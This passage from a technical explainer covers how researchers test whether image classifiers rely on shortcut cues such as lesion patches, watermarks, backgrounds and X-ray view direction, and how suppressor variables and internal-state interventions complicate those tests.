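The networks trained with patches were at least eight times as sensitive as those trained on lesions without them. As the patch became more visible, the average output of the ResNet-18 trained with patches crossed from "melanoma" to "healthy".

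The networks trained without patches barely reacted to them, while the retrained VGG16 lost 33 points, possibly because Nauta and colleagues trained only its final layers and left it with visual features learned from everyday photos. In the table, the ImageNet versions respond more to patches than the lesion networks trained without patches, though the difference is negligible for ResNet-18. Penzel and Denzler suggest that colour is very useful for recognising everyday objects. A network that keeps features learned from everyday photos may still react to bright patches, even if training on the lesion photos does not reinforce that reaction.

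Gradual insertion also reveals effects that a two-picture comparison would miss. In a hypothetical example from Penzel and Denzler, turning a young person's brown hair grey might raise a program's estimate of their age, but turning it fully white might lower the estimate again, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown and white would suggest that hair colour has no effect.

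### Swapping one cue for another

Le and colleagues ran a swap test on Waterbirds by pasting the same test birds onto land and water backgrounds. They also varied the share of training birds on the "wrong" background while keeping the number of training photos the same. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy.

| Training birds on the wrong background | Landbirds: on land → on water | Waterbirds: on water → on land |
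|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% → 98% | 83% → 84% |
| 25% | 99% → 95% | 90% → 74% |
| 5% | 99% → 78% | 91% → 46% |
| 0% | 99% → 34% | 94% → 22% |

Swapping the background changed accuracy by at most one point when the background carried no information in training, so neither kind of background was a distractor in itself. The effect grew steadily as the correlation in training became stronger. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background classified some of them correctly, so it had also learned something about the birds.

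The ImageNet watermark allows a swap test on a shortcut that arose by accident. In the test described earlier, Li, Evtimov and colleagues overlaid the validation photos with the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in half-transparent white, almost from edge to edge. Across all the models they tested, including several trained on far larger collections, accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average, while accuracy on the carton photos rose by 26.7 points.

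Some of the errors were clearly "carton" predictions, such as a goldfish photo that was classified as a carton once it had the watermark. But across the models, the average probability of "carton" over all photos rose by only 1.74 points, so, as with ResNet-50 alone, we can't conclude from these figures that most of the errors were "carton" predictions.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues then replaced the text and measured ResNet-50 again:

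| Watermark | Change in overall accuracy | Change on carton photos |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" in Chinese, three times | −26.64 | +40 |
| "Shortcut" in Korean, twice | −12.30 | +34 |
| Chinese numerals from one to six | −6.12 | +22 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | −2.66 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" in English | −6.39 | +8 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | −7.79 | +4 |
| Latin letters from a to l | −5.54 | +4 |

The two columns measure different things. The Chinese numerals and the Latin letters lowered overall accuracy by about the same amount, but the numerals raised accuracy on cartons by 22 points and the letters by only 4. The Arabic text lowered overall accuracy more than the Japanese text did and raised carton accuracy much less. This suggests that the Arabic text acted mainly as clutter, while the Japanese text was fairly unobtrusive and ResNet-50 associated it with cartons. ImageNet's validation set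 has only 50 carton photos, so a 4-point change is two photos and could easily be chance.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters more than its content. This holds for the meaning of the text, since the numerals also worked, but the appearance of the characters does matter. They note that the effect is strongest for complex characters like those in the training photos. Someone who tested only the English watermark would have found a loss of 6 points and almost no sign of the shortcut.

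Replacing the red marker with a single blue one would leave a similar doubt. If the effect disappears, the network may have learned to rely on the colour red, or blue may just stand out less against grass. Several replacements that vary in colour, shape and brightness would show which property the network uses.

### A score can move without changing the answer

Penzel and Denzler also trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with fur colour as the possible shortcut. They used ordinary photos for one network, only dark cats and light dogs for another, and only light cats and dark dogs for a third. The table shows the networks' accuracy on three test sets.

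| Training photos | Ordinary test photos | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.4% | 93.9% | 45.8% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.9% | 48.5% | 92.8% |

They then gradually darkened the fur in a photo of a dog, using an image editor that follows written instructions. Both networks trained on biased photos changed their classification along the way. The network trained on ordinary photos classified the animal as a dog throughout, although its score for "cat" rose. Its average change per step was 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.0109 and 0.0110 of the biased networks. A shuffling test ruled out chance for all three.

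A score based only on the size of the changes would make the three networks look alike, because it ignores direction and counts a rise followed by an equal fall as two movements. It also doesn't show whether the answer changes, which depends on how far the photo was from the decision boundary to begin with.

Testing only easy photos, which lie far from that boundary, would therefore make a network look safer than it is. But if every change in the score counted as a failure, almost any network would fail.

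Darkening the fur moved the ordinary network's score toward "cat", even though dark fur was slightly more common among dogs in its training photos (1,864 dark dogs and 1,740 dark cats). The response was therefore probably not a shortcut learned from the training labels. The darker fur may have obscured features that identify a dog, or the edit may have changed more than the colour.

Penzel and Denzler write that the biased networks disregarded the animal and followed the fur in the edited photo, but the networks didn't do this in general. A network that used only fur colour would get nearly everything wrong on the reversed test set, yet the two biased networks got 46% and 48% right. Some of the photos they got right may have been in the wrong set, since another AI model had sorted them by fur colour, but in many of them the rest of the animal probably influenced the networks more than the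 fur did.

### The object alone and the cue alone

The cue-only test pairs naturally with showing the object without the cue. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel used both tests in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (November 2026). They pasted small pictures of clothing from ten classes onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. In training, the shortcut matched the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time.

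The object-only pictures showed the clothing on a uniform background in the dataset's average colour. The shortcut-only pictures showed the square, the background scene or the colour cast without the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues subtracted one accuracy from the other:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{FG}}-A_{\text{SC}},$$

where $A_{\text{FG}}$ is the accuracy on object-only pictures and $A_{\text{SC}}$ the accuracy on shortcut-only ones. A network that scored 70% on the clothing and 90% on the shortcut would have a foreground preference of −20 points.

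A normally trained ResNet-18 did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone at every strength of correlation, even when the square had matched the class only half the time. It did better on background scenes and colour casts than on the clothing only when the correlation was high. The square may have had more influence because it was plain and always in the same place, and so easy for the network to extract.

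The sign of $\Phi$ does not show which cue the classifier would rely on more in a complete picture. The shortcut always matched the class in the shortcut-only pictures, so 100% accuracy was achievable, whereas accuracy on the clothing also depends on how hard the clothing is to recognise. A cue's effect can also reverse once the object is visible, as it did for the cats in the red-marker experiment.

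Dembinsky and colleagues therefore also tested complete pictures with the shortcut assigned at random. As the correlation in training strengthened, accuracy on these pictures fell, most steeply for the square and the colour cast. This is more direct evidence that the network used the shortcuts in complete pictures.

They used the same tests to evaluate training methods meant to focus a network on the object. Methods that penalised heat maps for highlighting anything else increased the share of the heat map on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Adding object-only pictures to the training data raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points and produced the clearest shift in $\Phi$. Part of that shift may be due to familiarity, because the network had been trained on the kind of picture that $A_{\text{FG}}$ measures. This objection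 does not apply to the accuracy gain, which was measured on complete pictures.

### Edited chest X-rays

Some cues can't be cut out and pasted because they affect the whole image. A chest X-ray, for example, looks different depending on whether the beam passes through the patient from the front or from the back. Very ill patients often can't stand, which limits the choice of direction, so a network could learn to use the direction as a sign of disease.

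Xing, Rasal and colleagues built a generator that redraws an X-ray as if it had been taken from the other side (*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, September 2026). They also trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The training data linked effusion to the side the X-ray was taken from, with ten different strengths.

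Changing the view changed the diagnosis in 11% of cases with no such link and in 47% with the strongest link. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on real X-rays for all ten classifiers and did not reveal the problem.

The 11% is a control, because nothing in that classifier's training linked the view to effusion. If all ten classifiers received the same edited X-rays, the generator's mistakes can't explain the 36-point rise.

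Xing and colleagues also used two kinds of control image. They had the generator redraw an X-ray without changing anything, or change an attribute and then change it back. In both cases, the result should match the original. When they adapted a generator to X-rays from a different source but left its image encoder and decoder unchanged, the controls showed that it altered the area around the lungs even when it was supposed to change nothing. Adapting the encoder and decoder as well reduced the average difference between the result and the original from 0.092 to 0.015, on a scale where 0 means no perceptible difference.

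An experimenter should also run the classifier on pictures that have been redrawn but not otherwise changed. If the diagnosis changes on these pictures, the redrawing caused it. The sham edit in a removal test is the same precaution.

### When the edit is at fault

A test that pastes in a cue can miss a real shortcut. If the network learned to recognise a marker in one corner, at one size and with a soft shadow, it may not respond to a sharp-edged copy in the middle of the lawn. The test can also suggest a shortcut that the network hasn't learned, as when patches the retrained VGG16 had never seen caused it to miss a third of the malignant lesions. Replacing the marker in one marked dog photo with a marker cut from another would show how much the pasting itself matters.

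The cue can also cover the object. Nauta and colleagues discarded 131 of their 492 malignant photos for this reason, although including them made no significant difference. The ImageNet watermark can cover the object too. A patch of neutral texture in the same place is a useful comparison.

Generators may also change more than the cue. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check each edited X-ray. After one version of their generator changed the view, the classifiers' output still matched the original effusion status in 73% of the images, compared with 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age. The checking classifiers also make mistakes, so the generator did not cause all of the mismatches in the other 27%. But the lower figure for view changes suggests that they sometimes added or removed signs of fluid. If the classifier being tested changed its diagnosis in response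 to those signs, it would be correct, but the test would still count the change as evidence of a shortcut.

When Xing and colleagues used a general-purpose, text-guided editor to change the effusion, the patient's apparent sex stayed the same in only 68% of the pictures, against 98% for their own method on a comparable task. Edits can also fail, and if nobody checks, a failed edit can be mistaken for evidence that the network ignores the cue. Xing and colleagues' generator succeeded in 73% of its attempts to add or remove medical devices, and Penzel and Denzler show two animal photos whose backgrounds their editor could not change properly at various settings.

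The hardest problem to notice is a generator that has learned the same false association as the classifier. Suppose an image generator learned from photos in which nearly all dogs had red markers. If it were then used to add a marker to a photo of a cat, it might also lengthen the cat's muzzle slightly. The classifier's prediction would shift toward "dog", and the experimenter would attribute the shift to the marker. This is a hypothetical example, not a measured result, but it is possible in principle because image generators, like classifiers, learn from correlations in their training data.

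To repair a classifier, Xing and colleagues supplemented the most strongly biased training data with X-rays whose view a generator had changed. When they tested the classifier with the same kind of generator, changing the view altered 11.5% of the diagnoses, compared with 59.3% without the repair. But the classifier may have learned to ignore that generator's edits rather than real differences in view. Testing it on X-rays of the same patient taken from both sides would show which it had learned.

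Pairs of real photographs are sometimes easy to make. Penzel and Denzler put three toy animals on a turntable and photographed them from all sides to see how orientation affects CLIP. The match between picture and correct name was best when the animal stood sideways and worst when it faced toward or away from the camera. They used no image generator, so the animal was certain to be the same one throughout. For the red marker, the equivalent is to photograph a cat, put a marker beside it, and take another photograph before the cat moves.

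## When a model detects a cue in order to discount it

Every test so far changes a cue and measures the effect on the output. If the output changes, the network relies on the cue, but not necessarily as evidence for a class. It may use the cue to correct for a disturbance elsewhere in the picture. Such a cue is called a suppressor, and it can look like a shortcut on a heat map, in a removal test and in an insertion test.

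Suppose the dogs in a set of photos have pale fur and the cats dark fur, and the photographer's lamp was brighter on some days than others. An animal that looks dark could be a cat, or a dog in poor light. The wall behind the animals is equally bright for dogs and cats on average, so by itself it doesn't help tell them apart. But it shows how bright the lamp was, which a network can use to work out the fur's true colour. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, give this kind of background as an example of a suppressor in photographs. Haufe and colleagues add weather conditions and objects that partly cover the one to be classified.

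### A suppressor in numbers

Wilming and colleagues reduce the problem to two features. Let $z$ be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let $n$ be how much brighter the lamp was than usual. The brightness of the fur, $x_1$, and of the wall, $x_2$, both measured from their averages, are

$$x_1=z+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

The label is the sign of $z$. The model computes $x_1-x_2$ and outputs "dog" if the result is positive. Since $x_1-x_2=z+n-n=z$, the model is always right. A model given only the wall would be right half the time.

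As an illustration, suppose $n$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One test of the wall paints it the same average grey in every photo, which sets $x_2$ to 0. The model's result becomes $z+n$, which has the wrong sign for a dog when $n$ is below −1 and for a cat when $n$ is above +1, so accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. A second test swaps walls between photos at random. The result becomes $z+n-n'$, where $n'$ comes from a different photo, and accuracy falls to 76%. Both tests make the wall look important, although it carries no information about the label. Wilming and colleagues derive the same pattern for partly correlated noise. Measured by squared error, random swapping gives the suppressor exactly twice the importance that setting it to zero does.

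An insertion test is even more misleading. Take a photo of a dog in average light, with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. The result is 1, so the answer is "dog". Painting the wall brighter, so that $x_2=2$, changes the result to −1 and the answer to "cat". The same change in a photo of a cat moves the result from −1 to −3. Both results move by 2 toward "cat". By the measures defined earlier, this is a directional push with no loss of separation, which is what a pure shortcut to "cat" would produce.

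No lamp could have produced the painted photo, because a lamp bright enough to give $x_2=2$ would also have lightened the fur, giving $x_1=3$. The model's result would then be 1, which is still "dog". The remedy is to change the cue together with its effect on the scene, either by relighting the whole picture or by retaking it under a brighter lamp. Haufe and colleagues make this point with a variant in which $x_1$ is the label minus $x_2$ and the model adds the two features. Changing $x_2$ along with its effect on $x_1$ leaves that model's output unchanged.

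Unedited photos offer another check. If the network used bright walls as a shortcut for "cat", it would misclassify some dogs in front of naturally bright walls. A network that corrects for the lamp gets those dogs right and fails only when someone edits the wall. So if a cue changes many answers when pasted in but causes few errors where it occurs naturally, it may be a suppressor. This check wasn't possible with the skin-lesion archive because none of its malignant lesions had a coloured patch.

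Corrections are rarely this complete in practice. If the disturbances in the fur and the wall had the same spread but a correlation of only 0.8, the best model would be $x_1-0.8x_2$, and it would be right 95% of the time. That is well above 84%, so training would still favour using the wall.

### Heat maps and suppressors

A dog photographed with $n=2$ has $x_1=3$ and $x_2=2$. For a linear model, several attribution methods multiply each feature by its weight, which gives the fur +3 and the wall −2. A heat map would show the wall as evidence for "cat", although walls are no brighter in cat photos than in dog photos. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one picture, and integrated gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel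 as the picture fades in from a blank one.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation methods on 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class occupied the upper-left and upper-right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the disturbance from the upper left. Many of the methods highlighted the upper-right corner. Some, including one that shuffles each pixel's values between images, gave it more importance than the lower-left corner, where the signal was free of the disturbance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the pixels carrying the class signal from the rest, LIME and the shuffling method levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost always right.

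Clark and colleagues extended the test to nonlinear networks. Their 64-by-64-pixel images contain T-shaped or L-shaped figures on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a figure carries information about the noise on a pixel inside it. They compared sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of model, and in most cases smoothing the noise made the heat maps worse. When the figures could appear anywhere in a smoothed background, a simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network, located them better than nearly all sixteen methods.

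The filter had an advantage because the figures in that task had clear outlines and stood out strongly. Clark and colleagues also set the strength of the figures separately for each background so that the models reached 80% accuracy. In three of their four tasks, part of the difference between smoothed and unsmoothed noise may therefore come from how visible the figures were.

A proposed correction appeared in 2025. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start from a linear approximation of the network around one picture, as LIME does. Their method, PatternLocal, then replaces each feature's weight with a measure of how the feature varies with the approximation's output $\tilde y$ across similar training pictures:

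$$a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. In the lamp example, $\tilde y=x_1-x_2=z$. The fur varies with $z$ and the wall doesn't, so with $\lambda=0$ the weights of 1 and −1 become scores of 1 and 0.

The correction depends on which pictures count as "similar". Gjølbye and colleagues prove that a suppressor gets a score of zero in a three-feature example, but the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset. If the method gave weight only to pictures very close to the one in question, the features would vary almost independently among them, and the correction would disappear because the scores would be nearly proportional to the original weights.

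On the T and L figures, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the harder tasks, but it did no better than the edge filters when the figures could move and the noise was smoothed. The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance, so lower scores are better. When they counted every region, PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than the 0.101 of integrated gradients. When they counted only regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.102 against 0.158 for the runner-up, although 83% of its importance still lay outside the lesions.

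They tuned each method's settings, where it had any, on images whose correct answers they knew, which isn't possible for an ordinary photo. PatternLocal also assumes that a position means roughly the same thing in every picture, which is reasonable for brain scans but not for photos in which the dog may be anywhere.

### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

The wall does influence the model in the lamp example. Painting it grey lowers accuracy by 16 points, so a heat map that highlights the wall shows a real dependence. Someone relying on a map that left it out would have no warning that hanging a dark curtain behind the animals could affect the model's predictions. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features associated with the label, and grant that influence can be worth knowing when debugging. But they argue that the fur and the wall can't vary independently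 in real photos, so changing one alone gives limited insight into how the model behaves in normal use.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that different people need different explanations. A developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex needs to know whether the model exploits that information or subtracts its effect from something else, which a feature-importance score doesn't show.

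Association with the label isn't a reliable way to judge a single feature, either. In one of Clark and colleagues' tasks, every picture contains two figures, each lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the figures match in this respect. Each figure is light equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label, but the two figures together determine it. Clark and colleagues therefore rightly count the figures' pixels as important. A feature that isn't associated with the label on its own is a suppressor only if the model uses it to cancel a disturbance.

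A heat map that highlights a suppressor is wrong only if the map is supposed to show evidence for a class. A highlighted wall or marker is a reason to run further tests, because the colour of the highlight doesn't show how the classifier uses the cue.

### Background patches that resemble the summary

Similar doubts arise when researchers look inside a network. Many vision transformers have a summary token in addition to the tokens for the patches. It belongs to no part of the picture, and the network reads the label from it after the last layer. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by the similarity of its final state $x_p$ to the summary token $q$:

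$$S_p=\frac{x_p\cdot q}{\lVert x_p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}.$$

In photos with a single labelled object, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the box around the object only 42.7% of the time for a transformer, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, where the average over all positions replaced the summary token.

They then masked patches in the images given to a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Masking the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of each image, left accuracy unchanged or raised it by as much as 1.2 points. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% cut accuracy by up to 60%.

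Shi and colleagues call the cause "lazy aggregation". They argue that because a label describes the whole picture and every patch can exchange information with every other, the network learns to represent the class through irrelevant background patches. They call this a background shortcut, but in the sense used here, that would mean the network treats the background as evidence for the class, for example water as evidence for a waterbird. ImageNet's test photos have much the same backgrounds as its training photos, so hiding such evidence should usually lower accuracy, but accuracy didn't fall. The network may still use the background when it is visible and manage without it when it isn't, and we can't tell from accuracy alone.

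The result fits better with these patches storing information that came from the object. Shi and colleagues infer that foreground information spreads into the background during training. If so, a high score shows where class information was copied to, not where it came from. The masking test can't show whether the network relies on the copies, because it hides a patch's pixels but keeps its token, which the network can still write to. The masks may also have helped classification, because they leave a rough outline of the object.

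The simplest version of the storage account is that the network uses background patches only because it lacks space elsewhere, and one result counts against this. Other researchers have given transformers extra blank tokens, called registers, to hold information about the whole picture. If lack of space were the only reason, registers should have moved the high scores back to the object, but the top patch fell inside the box 41.5% of the time, slightly less often than without them. Letting each patch exchange information only with its neighbours did raise the figure in a smaller transformer, from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Spreading information widely therefore seems to help classification.

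### Reading a cue from internal states

To find out whether information stored in a network affects its output, an experimenter has to change that information inside the network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a transformer trained to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. They used activation patching, which meant copying a token's state from one picture into the same layer while the network processed another picture, then letting the network finish. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the count from a single token's state.

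In the last layers, probes could read the count from the shapes' tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet replacing a token could change the answer. For example, when a shape appeared in both a two-shape picture and a one-shape picture, copying its token from the first into the second changed the answer to "two". Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but replacing that token affected the answer only near the end.

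Huang and Chang used one network and very simple pictures, and with three or four shapes the copied tokens often shifted the answer only part of the way. But a single clear case is enough to show that a readable state may have no effect and a barely readable one may have a large effect. The storage account of the background patches would also predict the inert tokens in the last layers.

A probe for the red marker has the same limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while reading different directions in the network's internal state, and that the network may use none of them. The remedy is to change the state along one direction and see whether the output responds. In a simple version, let $h$ be the state and $v$ a direction of length 1 that separates marked photos from unmarked ones. The experimenter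 replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t\,v,$$

where $t$ is the typical value of $h\cdot v$ in unmarked photos. Everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. Changing the state along several random directions by the same amount gives a baseline, because any large enough change may disturb the output.

*Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026) applies concept interventions to shortcuts whose appearance is not known in advance. The researchers searched a network trained on biased pictures for recurring local patterns that predict the class, then looked for the same patterns in a second network trained without the bias. The patterns were still distinct in the second network, so a network can represent a cue even when the cue did not help predict the class in training. Weakening the patterns through targeted interventions changed what the predictions relied on,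 which could not have been shown just by finding the patterns in the network.

Correlations between concepts also cause false alarms. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) note in *ICON Decomposition* that testing concepts for readability one at a time flags those that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other. If most marked photos were taken on grass, a probe for the marker may partly detect the grass. Their method therefore examines many concepts together.

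*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) instead compares three networks: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspect attribute itself. If the tested network ranks image regions more like the attribute predictor than the balanced network does, that suggests a shortcut. However, the rankings come from attribution maps, which also assign importance to suppressors, so a network that used the marker only to correct for it might produce a similar ranking.

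### Replacing a cue's states layer by layer

Activation patching can also show at what depth a network stops needing the place where a cue appeared. Wang and Lu did this in *Inference Dynamics* with pairs of pictures that differed only in the cue. They ran the network on both pictures. At one layer at a time, they replaced the states at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture, and then let the network finish. Let $z_c(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class for the original picture, $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ its logit for the picture without cue $q$, and $z^{\text{wd}}_{l,c}$ its logit after the replacement at layer $l$. The withdrawability of the cue at that layer is

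$$W_l=\frac{z_c(x)-z^{\text{wd}}_{l,c}}{z_c(x)-z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

In an invented example, the logit is 5.0 with the cue and 3.0 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the logit to 3.4, withdrawability is $1.6/2.0=0.8$, so the replacement undoes 80% of the cue's effect. If a replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 4.8, withdrawability is 0.1.

Wang and Lu call a cue locked in once withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays there for several layers. They also measured what share of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's original location. The table shows how often that share declined before withdrawability did, how often a stable lock-in occurred, and where it typically began, on a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 1 (the last).

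| Dataset | Network | Spread came first | Stable lock-in | Median start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Usually, then, a cue's influence spread to other parts of the network's internal state before its original location stopped mattering. In Waterbirds, the cue was the entire background, so after lock-in the influence of the water or land must have been mostly in the positions that show the bird or in the transformer's summary token. Some loss of withdrawability is unavoidable in a transformer that reads the label from a summary token, because replacing patch tokens after the last layer can't affect the answer. Lock-in typically began about 60% of the way through the network, which is more informative than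 the fact that it occurred.

After lock-in, changing the original location no longer removes the cue's influence, but that influence isn't necessarily permanent. The best layer for a correction came before lock-in in 83% to 91% of cases, and correcting there gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best correction after lock-in. Wang and Lu trained a small additional network to choose the layer and fill in cue-free states. On Waterbirds, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 85.7% for editing the background in the picture.

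These results apply only to cues that supported the prediction. Wang and Lu kept a pair only if removing the cue lowered the logit of the predicted class by at least a set amount. This excludes contextual distractors for the predicted class, such as a red marker that lowers the cat logit in a cat image the network still classifies correctly. A marker that made the network classify a cat as a dog could have passed the filter, but only as support for "dog". We therefore can't infer from the study whether distractors spread and lock in the same way.

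The formula doesn't suit a cue that the network discounts, either. If the correction is complete, the logit is the same with and without the cue, so the denominator is zero. The plain difference $z_c(x)-z^{\text{wd}}_{l,c}$ still works in that case.

### Telling ignoring from correcting

A network can avoid a cue by ignoring it or by correcting for it, and the lamp example shows how to tell which:

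| What the network does with the lamp's brightness | Wall and fur change together | Only the wall changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Output stays the same | Output stays the same |
| Corrects for it | Output stays the same | Output changes |
| Treats a bright wall as evidence for "cat" | Output moves toward "cat" as the lamp brightens | Output moves toward "cat" as the wall brightens |

A network that ignores the lamp has to recognise the animals by something other than apparent fur colour, such as the shape of their ears.

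Unlike a lamp, a red marker in the corner doesn't change how the animal looks. It may still disturb the animal features inside the network, where early layers mix signals from neighbouring positions, and later layers may then cancel the disturbance. Erasing the marker from the photo removes both the disturbance and the signal used to correct it, so the output would stay the same whether the network ignores the marker or corrects for it. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to change the internal states that encode the marker and leave the disturbed animal features alone. If the output then changes, and control changes of the same size have little effect, the network is probably correcting for the marker. If the output stays the same, the marker may be encoded but unused, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong states.

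Showing avoidance first requires evidence that the complete cue has almost no effect. A difference that could be due to chance isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large effect. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a shift in the logits would matter, then collect enough photos to rule it out. In the earlier example, 30 photos determined the average shift only to within about 0.4, and narrowing that to 0.1 would take nearly 400. The experimenter should test aligned and conflicting images separately and check that the individual shifts are small, not just their average.

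A correction can also go too far. If the model in the lamp example computed $x_1-1.5x_2$, it would get $z-0.5n$. It would be right 97.7% of the time, but a brighter lamp would push every photo toward "cat", even with the whole scene relit. In this way, a network can detect a cue, discount it and still make errors because of it. Overcorrection could also explain the gain from covering Gu and Shi's magenta square, if the black filler wasn't responsible.

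Whether a network ignores a cue or corrects for it matters when conditions change. A network that ignores the wall will do equally well in front of a curtain, but one that uses the wall to correct for the lamp drops to 84% accuracy in the example if the curtain always looks like a wall in average light. A network that corrects for red markers could similarly fail if a marker were too faded for it to detect but still disturbed its other features.

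## Judging whether the use of a cue is harmful

Suppose the tests have shown that the dog-and-cat network treats the red marker as a sign of a dog. Whether that is harmful depends on the standard used, and there are at least three. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) calls a cue harmful if its correlation with the label makes the training task easier. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls it harmful if the cue alone can make the classifier predict a class when the object is absent. People who use the classifier will mostly care whether the cue lowers accuracy where they use it, either overall or for some group of images.

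Researchers don't agree on what makes a correlation "spurious". In statistics, the word describes a correlation without a causal link. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. In 44% of the papers, researchers objected that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it causes harm, and in 18% that a person wouldn't use it. Some papers included several of these objections.

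Bell and Wang also point out that papers concerned with new data rarely specify which data they mean. No classifier can do well on every possible set of pictures, so a claim that a cue lowers accuracy in use is incomplete without a description of that use.

### Whether the cue makes training easier

Murali and colleagues start from cues that predict the label in the training data but not in the test data. Let $\Psi(X,y)$ be the difficulty, for a given network, of predicting the label $y$ from the training picture $X$. Let $\Psi(X,y\mid do(s))$ be the difficulty after someone breaks the link between the cue $s$ and the label. The cue is harmful for that network if

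$$\Psi(X,y)<\Psi(X,y\mid do(s)),$$

and benign otherwise. The idea is that a network learns whatever is easiest, so a cue that is harder to learn than the object does no damage.

Their main measure of difficulty is prediction depth. At each layer, they classify a picture by the labels of the 29 training pictures whose internal states are most similar to its own. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification stops changing, and it is low for easy pictures.

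The idea was tested on pictures called Dominoes, each made of two small images stacked vertically. The bottom image defined the label, and the top image was perfectly correlated with that label in training. A ResNet-18 was trained on these pictures and then tested on pictures with the top half blanked. The table shows averages over four runs, with each dataset's mean prediction depth in brackets.

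| Top half, merely correlated | Bottom half, defines the label | Accuracy, complete pictures | Accuracy, top half blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
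| Planes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| Characters with a patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

When the top half was harder to learn than the bottom half, the network could still classify pictures without it. When the top half consisted of easy digits, accuracy without it fell to about 50%, which is chance for two classes. All the networks classified complete pictures almost perfectly, so ordinary test accuracy didn't reveal this difference.

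In the last row, one of the two classes of characters had a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner. The patch was easier to learn than the digits, but accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small gap in difficulty, which they say let the random starting point of training determine which cue the network used. This is plausible, but the gap between digits and clothes was only slightly larger (1.7 against 1.1), and accuracy in those runs always stayed near chance. Either way, knowing that a cue is easy to learn isn't enough to tell whether a particular network relies on it.

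Blanking paints the top half black, which could itself disrupt the network. This did almost no damage in three of the six rows, so a black half isn't disruptive in general. But a network that had learned to look for the patch may treat a black half as a sign of the class without the patch. It would then give every picture the same label and score 50%, even if it had also learned something about the bottom half. Checking whether the logits still separate the two classes would show whether it had learned anything about that half.

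Other ways of removing context have similar side effects. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports that in image search, removing the surroundings from a picture of an object can make it resemble pictures of other kinds of objects on plain backgrounds more than it resembles pictures of the same kind of object.

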